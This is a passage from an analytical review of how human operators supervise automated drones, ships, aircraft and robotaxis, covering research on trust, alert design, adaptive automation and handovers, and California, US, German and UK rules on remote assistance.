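These complaints fit poorly with the official explanation of the Uruzgan air strike, that the Predator crew had too much information. The nine pilots also had full screens, but often could not find what they needed on them. Removing half the data would not have helped a pilot whose display showed a believable but outdated speed.

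The two accounts are compatible, because missing information can create work. A pilot who sees only the current oil temperature has to keep checking it against a remembered value, whereas a graph shows the change in one look. In terms of Senders's model, the graph reduces the number of looks the pilot needs. The interviews also included reports of overload. One pilot recalled being "at capacity" and also described paying less attention at low points in the body's daily rhythm. Others found constant monitoring tiring. A crew with too much data may still lack the data it needs.

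It is hard to tell from an interview whether a warning never appeared or the pilot overlooked it. One pilot said, "we didn't receive a warning, which was weird", and that may be true. But before a drone crashed near Nogales, its console displayed an engine-out warning, and the pilot did not recognise the problem. If that drone had landed safely, the pilot might have told an interviewer in good faith that there had been no warning. Only a recording of the display could show whether a warning appeared.

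The interviewers also asked for events that had not ended in a crash or other bad outcome, so the study complements accident reports. But because the pilots overcame every problem they described, the interviews cannot show which problems are most likely to destroy an aircraft. The pilots chose which events to describe, and more than half of the interviews were with crews of one type of aircraft, the RAF's Reaper. The sample of nine people was large enough to find that stale data can mislead a pilot, but too small to estimate how often this happens.

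### What raises and lowers trust

The pilots' remarks about trust were mostly about whether they understood the automation and what the aircraft was doing. The most common reason for distrust was not knowing enough about how the automation worked (17 remarks), followed by uncertainty about the aircraft's status (16) and problems with the equipment or its data (14). The most common reason for trust was experience of the system working or coping with a failure (14), followed by being able to tell what the aircraft was doing (11).

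A failure did not necessarily destroy trust. One pilot whose drone had lost an engine still trusted the system, because the crew had planned the fail-safe heights in advance and the pilot knew that the parachute and airbag would deploy. Another regained trust by working out what had happened and why.

Distrust can lead a pilot to interfere with automation that is working properly. One pilot said that the functions that hold speed or height sometimes seem to do the opposite of what the pilot asked, which creates an urge to take control until the reason becomes clear. For example, an autopilot could lower the nose to regain speed when the pilot wanted to climb. A pilot who took over then might make matters worse.

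Pilots could also protect the aircraft without taking over completely. One who suspected that the automation was receiving bad data increased the airspeed, which left more room for error. Another was content to rely on a protective function.

Some of the pilots could not have flown their aircraft by hand, so they had to rely on the automation whether or not they trusted it. A researcher who measured trust by how rarely operators step in would wrongly conclude that these pilots trusted the automation completely.

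Pilots with a background in crewed aircraft seemed more sceptical in the interviews. One complained that a drone's readings pass through a series of computers before they reach the screen, while in a crewed aircraft they only travel from the back to the front. Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation* by surveying 38 drone operators. Those with at least 100 hours in crewed aircraft rated drone systems significantly less trustworthy than the others did, but the two groups did not differ in their general tendency to trust automation.

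It therefore seems unlikely that flying crewed aircraft simply attracts people who distrust machines. Former cockpit pilots may judge drones against a higher standard, or notice the loss of sound and motion more. They may also fly different drones, or have had different training. The survey cannot show whose ratings were more accurate. If the drones were less reliable than crewed aircraft, the sceptics may have been better judges, and training them to trust the system more would be a mistake.

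### Remote control centres for ships

Few people have operated uncrewed ships, so researchers have used evidence from drones. Lynch and colleagues studied the Watchkeeper crash partly to inform the design of control centres for ships. In the doctoral thesis *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) then used the same interview method with seven operators of uncrewed vessels and four experts on the vessels' development.

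The 11 participants discussed an imaginary job in which an operator in a control centre watches a ship survey a stretch of coast, sailing up and down in parallel lines. Some of their answers were therefore predictions, but the operators also recalled real faults.

Displays were again the most common subject, with 105 remarks. Mariners talked about losing "ship sense", the feeling for a vessel that comes from its motion, sound and vibration. They can recover a little of it from video. One operator who had been told to expect a swell of 0.1 metres could tell from the rolling picture that the waves were higher, though not by how much.

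Waves could also interrupt the link. One operator described a vessel that could survive three-metre waves but in practice was limited to much smaller ones, because its antenna lost its line of sight to the satellite as the vessel rose and fell. Problems switching between the satellite and the mobile phone network then delayed the data and sometimes made the vessel stop and hold its position. The operator would need to understand this sequence to know why the vessel had stopped. Other participants reported that lost links had sometimes led to collisions with navigation buoys.

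Remote operators have trouble checking whether a reading is correct. On a crewed ship, an officer who sees an alarming engine temperature can phone the engineer, who can check whether the sensor is broken. An operator in a control centre can only compare the reading with others. One participant said that satellite positioning in parts of the eastern Mediterranean could be off by up to a mile. Participants wanted several independent sources for important information and some indication of how old it was.

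Distrust of one instrument could also spread to others. When a vessel stopped transmitting AIS data (radio messages that identify ships and give their positions), its operator still believed the reported position but doubted the other information. The same operator found the cameras "useless" while passing through an anchorage and described the passage as the most stressful moment of their career.

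The participants also worried about excessive trust. One said that a crew gets used to an alarm that is always on and stops checking whether the hatch is open or the engine is hot. General wariness may not prevent this. Lynch cites an experiment in which most of the navigation students said they trusted their systems only slightly, yet took eight minutes on average to stop trusting a faulty one.

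Lynch recommends replacing lost physical cues, but warns that putting them all on a screen could overload the operator. The interface should mainly display what the current task requires and use senses other than sight where possible. For handovers between operators, Lynch recommends a standard procedure that covers the automation's current mode and includes notes on recent faults. These notes are useful only if someone keeps them up to date.

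### Predicting errors in 421 steps

Lynch also tried to predict where operators would make mistakes on a survey ship whose software was still in development. Lynch listed everything the operator might have to do, using training materials, design documents and observations of software tests, and three specialists corrected the list. Of its 421 steps, 55 (13%) were part of a survey that went to plan, and 71% of those 55 were checks. The other 366 would be needed only if something went wrong.

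That is close to clumsy automation, because it leaves hundreds of rarely practised actions for when something goes wrong. However, the number of steps does not measure workload, because a step may take anywhere from a second to an hour, and no single emergency would require all 366.

Lynch then went through the steps with a standard list of error types and identified 510 possible errors. In 166 of them, the operator fails to do something, such as take manual control. In another 89, the operator takes the right action on the wrong object, such as changing the speed instead of the heading. Another 76 are skipped checks. Lynch rated 94% of the errors as unlikely, but 77 of the 510 could threaten the ship's safety.

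Nobody had made these errors, and the totals depend on how finely the analyst divides the task. The analyst also examines one step at a time, so the method is poor at identifying mistakes that follow from a false belief, like those near Nogales and at West Wales Airport.

Many of Lynch's 46 remedies are prompts, more noticeable alerts, or warnings that grow more insistent. Each is sensible for the error it addresses, but a serious fault could set off several at once, when the operator is busiest. Lynch recognises part of this problem and wants the most critical alerts to stand out. Designers would need to test the prompts together in a simulated emergency to find out whether they help the operator or add to the work.

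Watching routine operations does not show how operators take over when automation reaches its limits. Lynch observed two hour-long sessions of drone test flights, one with three drones, each with its own operator, and one with a single drone. The software caught some mistakes, such as unsuitable landing waypoints. But the automation stayed within its limits in both sessions, so no operator had to step in.

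## Trials of remedies and the rules on remote operation

Lynch's 46 remedies came from an analysis of what operators might do wrong, not from trials. In *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation*, Grindley, Parnell and colleagues (2025) read 188 papers to find out what others had tried, and kept 52, on drones, crewed aircraft, healthcare, ships, robots and air traffic control. These papers cover four kinds of remedy: better interfaces, training, changes to the automation, and changes to how organisations divide work. Grindley and colleagues concluded that the literature is small and that researchers still need to learn how much these remedies would help drone operators.

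Interfaces and automation are easier to test than the other two, since a researcher can switch a display on and off in an afternoon.

### Displays for people who watch several cars

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested a display meant to show operators which vehicle needs them. Each of the 24 participants watched videos of automated cars in fleets of three, five, seven and nine, for 15 minutes per fleet. Occasionally a car stopped, usually for about 20 seconds, and the participant had to decide whether it was stuck and needed a colleague to take it over.

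Each video had a timer showing how long the car had been stationary, a short message giving the reason, and a coloured border. Green meant the car was moving, amber meant it had been stationary for at least ten seconds but was expected to move again soon, and red meant it might be unable to continue. In each trial, the researchers omitted the amber alert from one car's last event.

Bogg and Birrell expected people to miss more stuck cars without the alert. Instead, people without it intervened more often, both when the car needed help and when it didn't. The alert therefore prevented some unnecessary interventions but also some necessary ones. Bogg and Birrell think a stationary car makes people want to act, and that the alert calms them by suggesting that the car understands its situation.

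A simpler explanation is that participants had learned what the colours meant. A green border indicated that a car was moving, so when a stationary car kept one, they had good reason to think something was broken. The missing alert also always came at the end of a trial, when people may have behaved differently anyway. The result shows that operators notice when an expected signal fails to appear, but it is a poor guide to how they would perform with a display that never had an amber alert.

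The messages influenced participants more than the colours did. When a car requested help, participants intervened 92% of the time, and when it didn't, they left it alone 94% of the time. This works well as long as the car's assessment is correct, but an operator who nearly always follows that assessment will add little when a car is stuck and fails to detect it.

Participants also grew impatient. The length of a stop and the chance of an intervention had a correlation of 0.83. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. Those stops averaged 45 seconds, and the display did not show the passengers' progress. Some participants suggested providing more information about passengers, which could come from a camera inside the car or from additional messages. A message such as "passenger still boarding" seems better, because cameras would give someone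 supervising nine cars nine more pictures to watch.

Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car send a confirmation when it is working as expected and send nothing when it is uncertain. This design would be risky on a real network, because a car that has lost its connection also sends nothing. The recommendation also fits badly with their finding that people respond very reliably to a direct request.

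### Alerts that vary with the situation

Designers can also change when and where an alert appears. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) describes two driving simulator studies done as groundwork for a car that would choose the best warning for its driver. In one, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice before the car stopped driving itself. In the other, 29 people had 7 seconds before a collision, and the warning appeared either straight ahead of them or on a tablet to the right of the wheel.

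The recommendations include long notice and a warning in the line of sight when there is no hazard but the surroundings are complex, and short notice and the lower display for hazards in simple surroundings. The advice about short notice goes beyond the experiments, because the study that varied the notice had no hazards and the study with hazards did not vary the notice. "Complex" also meant busy city streets in one study and fast rural roads in the other. Both studies gave warnings on a fixed plan, so nobody has yet driven with the adaptive system that the studies are meant to support.

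More urgent alerts don't always make people respond faster. Gomaa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which drivers on curved roads responded more slowly to urgent warnings than to non-urgent ones.

Remote operators already face a screen, so the choice between windscreen and tablet hardly applies to them. The amount of notice still matters, but a car can give 12 seconds' notice of a problem only if it detects the problem 12 seconds before reaching it, which at 50 kilometres an hour means from 167 metres away.

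### Adaptive automation

Some engineers would rather adjust how work is divided between the operator and the machine. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, distinguish three arrangements. In static automation, the division of work stays the same unless the operator switches a mode on or off. In adaptable automation, the operator can choose how much the machine does. In adaptive automation, the machine's share changes automatically with the operator's state or the demands of the task.

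In principle, an adaptive system does the opposite of clumsy automation. Sensors record signs such as heart rate, pupil size and eye movements, and a model uses them to continually estimate the person's workload. The computer takes over a task when the estimate is too high and gives one back when it is too low.

The main objection is that each adjustment is another handover. The operator has to notice it, work out who is now doing what, and pick up a task partway through. Whether the help is worth it depends on how long it lasts:

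net saving = s × t − 2c

Here s is the work that the automation saves each minute, t is the number of minutes it stays on, and c is the work that one switch adds for the operator. Suppose the automation saves 20 seconds of work a minute and each switch takes 10 seconds (both figures are invented). Switching it on and off again takes 20 seconds, so it saves the operator work only if it stays on for more than a minute.

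The loop can also cause repeated switching. When the computer takes a task, workload falls, which may prompt the computer to hand the task back, and then workload rises again. Engineers can prevent this by setting the workload threshold for giving work back well below the threshold for taking it, but the help then stays on longer than the operator needs it.

Workload is also hard to measure, since bodily signals are noisy and vary from person to person. In an experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, described in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues instead calculated workload from the tasks on the screen. Twenty-four Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once. They responded to lights, retuned a radio when they heard their call sign, kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and balanced fuel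 between tanks. When the predicted workload was too high, the system picked the task whose automation would relieve them most.

Each aviator worked under four conditions. The display was either transparent, showing the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, or opaque, showing much less. The switch to automation was either voluntary, with the computer making a suggestion the aviator could accept, or forced.

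Transparency increased the aviators' workload, with an effect size (η², which runs from 0 to 1) of 0.35, although the researchers had expected it to reduce workload and the laboratory's own review had recommended it a year earlier. The aviators also got worse at monitoring the lights and juggling the tasks, and they understood and anticipated the situation better with the opaque display (0.29). Voluntary switching had the largest effect, helping them keep their understanding through the change (0.58), and it improved their trust (0.34). Overall, the aviators did best with an opaque display and voluntary switching, and worst with a transparent display and forced switching.

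The likely reason is that the explanations were a fifth thing to attend to. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding them by default and letting pilots call them up, or showing them only in certain phases of flight.

Drone control stations should keep their mode displays despite this result. The experiment compared ways for aviators to start the automation and give it work. It did not test ways of taking the work back after a failure, as a remote operator must do in an emergency. An operator may need an explanation when the software goes wrong, even if the same explanation is a nuisance while the software works. Showing the current mode also takes far less reading than showing the reasons for every change.

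Voluntary switching, however, gives an overloaded person one more decision to make. It also doesn't help if the person has collapsed or hasn't noticed the problem, so some researchers defend forced switching as a safety net. At a robotaxi company, voluntary switching would mean that an agent accepts a car before becoming responsible for it, and the car would need something safe to do until then.

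### Handing back one question

In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose that software that reaches a limit keep control and get a person's input on the one point it cannot resolve, rather than hand over the whole task.

They illustrate this with an imaginary air traffic system that resolves conflicts between aircraft while a human controller sets the plans and goals. Two aircraft are due to pass less than five nautical miles apart. Turning one of them slightly right would be most efficient, but would take it closer to a neighbouring controller's airspace than the rules allow. A left turn is within the rules but makes the flight longer.

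In the proposed design, the software asks the controller whether the aircraft may fly 1.7 miles closer to the boundary than the rule allows, and adds that it has detected no conflicting traffic on the other side. The controller can answer by calling the neighbour, without working out the geometry. If the software asked whether to turn left or right, the controller would have to study both routes.

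The software also determines when to prompt the controller. It sets a deadline for the prompt by calculating the latest time at which an answer would still be useful and subtracting a fixed period for the controller to think. Before that deadline, it looks for a quiet moment, perhaps by tracking the controller's eyes. If there is no quiet moment, or no answer comes, it turns the aircraft left. The delay adds some miles to the flight but doesn't make it less safe.

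Waymo's cars had no such second option when they requested help from remote operators with dark traffic signals in San Francisco. A car that could turn onto another road before the junction if nobody replied in time would have caused less trouble, though its passengers might have had a long trip.

Nylin and colleagues intend the design only for situations that are not critical, and leave emergencies to alarms and backup systems. The robotaxi on the tram track, for example, has no harmless second option. The researchers worked through a single scripted case and did not test the design with controllers. Its obvious weak point is that the controller relies on the software to be right that there is no conflicting traffic. Leaving details out of a question makes it harder for people to catch mistakes in those details. In Austin, the Waymo that stopped for a school bus sent a narrow question and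 still received the wrong answer.

### Stopping and waiting for help

The usual fallback for a Level 4 car is a minimal risk condition. Once the car has stopped somewhere safe, the remote operator can spend a minute looking at every camera instead of guessing after ten seconds. This removes the cause of many timing errors and requires no special skill.

The fallback has to be automatic, because some failures leave no time for a remote operator to connect. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign after rounding errors shut down its driving software. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown.

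Moving to a safer place can do harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Staying put would have been much better in that case, but it would be the wrong choice on a tram track. The software has to choose between staying and moving using the same sensors that may already have given it a wrong picture of the scene.

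When many cars stop, the time pressure shifts to other people. If one stopping place in 100 blocks an ambulance's only route (an invented figure), a single stopped car will rarely block one, but 500 stopped cars will block about five. Waymo's changes after the blackout should reduce such stops in a power cut. In other emergencies, somebody has to be able to keep the cars out of an area or move them.

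### Practice and extra staff

The evidence for training and organisational remedies is weaker. The argument for training is Bainbridge's point that unused skills fade. The accidents partly fit this. The pilot near Nogales had not finished the training on handovers, whereas the Altair crew used a checklist and restarted the engine. But two cases cannot show how much practice operators need or how quickly the benefit wears off.

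A company with hundreds of agents could test whether practice helps by giving half of them a simulated emergency every month, then putting an unannounced one into everybody's shift and comparing the two groups' errors. It would have to pay agents for hours spent away from real requests. Agents might also learn the exercises instead of the job. If the simulation always has a tram coming from behind, they will learn to check the rear camera but may be no better prepared for a different surprise.

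An organisation can also have one person watch the fleet and another take over the cars that get stuck. Bogg and Birrell's participants worked this way, though the researchers didn't compare it with having one person do both jobs. Splitting the work lets the first person keep watching the other cars, but it adds a handover to a second person who starts with no knowledge of the car. A written note or a replay would help, but it would take a few more seconds.

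Adding people is the most expensive remedy, and it may help little if they see the same misleading picture as everyone else, as the Watchkeeper's spare pilot did.

### California's rules

Regulators have had to choose requirements before the research is finished. California's new regulations took two years of drafts and comments, and the state adopted them on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Some provisions took effect at once and others later, including the response times for emergency services, which began on 1 July. These are the main requirements for driverless testing in the California DMV regulations, with the support that each has:

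| Subject | Requirement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Staff who know the vehicle's situation answer within 30 seconds | The blackout shows the need; the exact figure is a judgement |
| Emergency areas | The company tells its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message | The same |
| Number of remote assistants | The company explains how it decides how many to have available | No ratio, which fits the evidence that capacity depends on the task |
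| Latency | The company reports the average and maximum, and how it tested that operations can cope with them | No limit; research offers no accepted one for remote assistance |
| Training | Staff pass an assessment for each type of request or driving task | Accidents support training in general, but not this scheme in particular |
| Licences | Assistants need a driving licence; remote drivers also need a permit, three years with a licence and a good record | Judgement |
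| Lost connections | The company has a backup network and a plan for failures | Accidents and interviews show that links fail |

Waymo's hotline missed the 30-second limit by a wide margin during the blackout, but the limit should be fairly cheap to meet. San Francisco's dispatchers had, on average, only about half a call in progress at any moment that afternoon and evening, and much of the call time was spent waiting. A few more people on the hotline could probably have answered all the dispatchers' calls promptly, unless it was also busy with calls from elsewhere. The limit covers only answering the phone, and moving the cars takes longer.

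Outsiders may find it hard to check whether companies comply. In comments on the draft, the SFMTA asked for monthly figures on how many emergency calls connect within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and complained that the proposed text didn't mention them. If a company certifies its hotline without publishing such figures, each city has to rely on its own phone records.

The state also no longer requires companies to report every disengagement, meaning every time a person or a fault switched off the automation. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, these reports included routine precautions and gave little insight into safety. Companies must now report system failures and "immobilizations", with details such as how long the car stood still and whether it was on rail tracks or in the way of an emergency vehicle.

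A stop counts as an immobilization only if the car is in an active traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 40 minutes while it waits for a remote assistant, and then drives on by itself, does not count. Nearly all of Waymo's stoppages during the blackout ended with the car driving on, so they would go unreported under this definition, and most of the record that was missing after the blackout would still be missing. Counting every stop in a traffic lane that lasts more than two minutes would fix this.

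The licence rules rest on a comparison between remote drivers and the test drivers who sit in automated cars. The SFMTA quotes the DMV as calling a remote driver "akin to a test driver", and questioned whether the proposed rules were adequate. The comparison is weak where it matters most, because a test driver sees the road directly and feels the car move. A clean driving record may well identify careful people, but it is not evidence that they can judge a gap through a delayed video feed. The California State Assembly adds that the DMV accepts foreign licences, so companies may keep their remote staff abroad.

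Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period on duty. Other remote drivers have no such limit, but the company must describe how it will prevent fatigue. The rules require neither a limit nor a description for remote assistants, the only remote staff that most of the companies say they use. Answering questions may be less tiring than driving, but nobody has published evidence that assistants can safely do it for more than 11 hours.

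### Fixed ratios and rules elsewhere

A bill in the California Legislature, SB 1246, would require at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every five passenger vehicles at all times. These workers would have to be in the United States and hold a California licence. If the ratio applied to Waymo's whole fleet, including parked cars, the company would need about 600 people on duty instead of about 70.

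The experiments in which people struggled with four vehicles are weak support for a limit of five per operator, because robotaxi agents don't have to follow every car. A better argument for the limit is that it would provide enough operators for a surge. The imaginary fleet of 800 vehicles would have 160 operators, more than the 134 needed in the surge, though they would have very little to do on an ordinary day. A limit on how long vehicles may wait for an answer would address the danger more directly, and would let companies choose between hiring agents and designing cars that request help less often.

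Federal rules in the United States are less specific about remote staff. NHTSA's reporting order requires crash data to be reported but sets no standards for the people who assist the cars. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, as introduced in the House of Representatives, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that their vehicles are safe. California already requires a safety case, which must cover remote operations.

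The FAA's standard rules for small drones allow a pilot to fly only one at a time without a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, under which one person could oversee several highly automated aircraft. The one-aircraft limit is cautious. In experiments, people could often manage two drones that mostly flew themselves, so the limit is stricter than the evidence justifies for drones of that kind. The experiments are much less help in deciding whether one person can safely oversee 20.

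Germany has regulated driverless vehicles since 2021. Its law requires a "technical supervisor", who can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or switch the vehicle off, but doesn't have to watch it all the time. The vehicle must signal that it needs a decision early enough for the supervisor to respond, and must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the connection fails. Research on takeover times gives good support for requiring an early signal, although the law doesn't specify a number of seconds. Like Shi and colleagues, Germany treats remote driving separately, and has allowed it on public roads under a trial ordinance since December 2025.

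In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates licensed operators, who will be responsible for vehicles that travel with no driver. The Act leaves most of the detail to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Meanwhile, companies can consult the British Standards Institution's 2025 guide to the human factors of remote operation. The Law Commission of England and Wales advised in 2023 that remote driving from abroad should be illegal until international agreements cover it. Its main concern was that the British authorities would find it hard to prosecute a driver in another country. This concern is legally sound but has little to do with how well the driver can take over a car.
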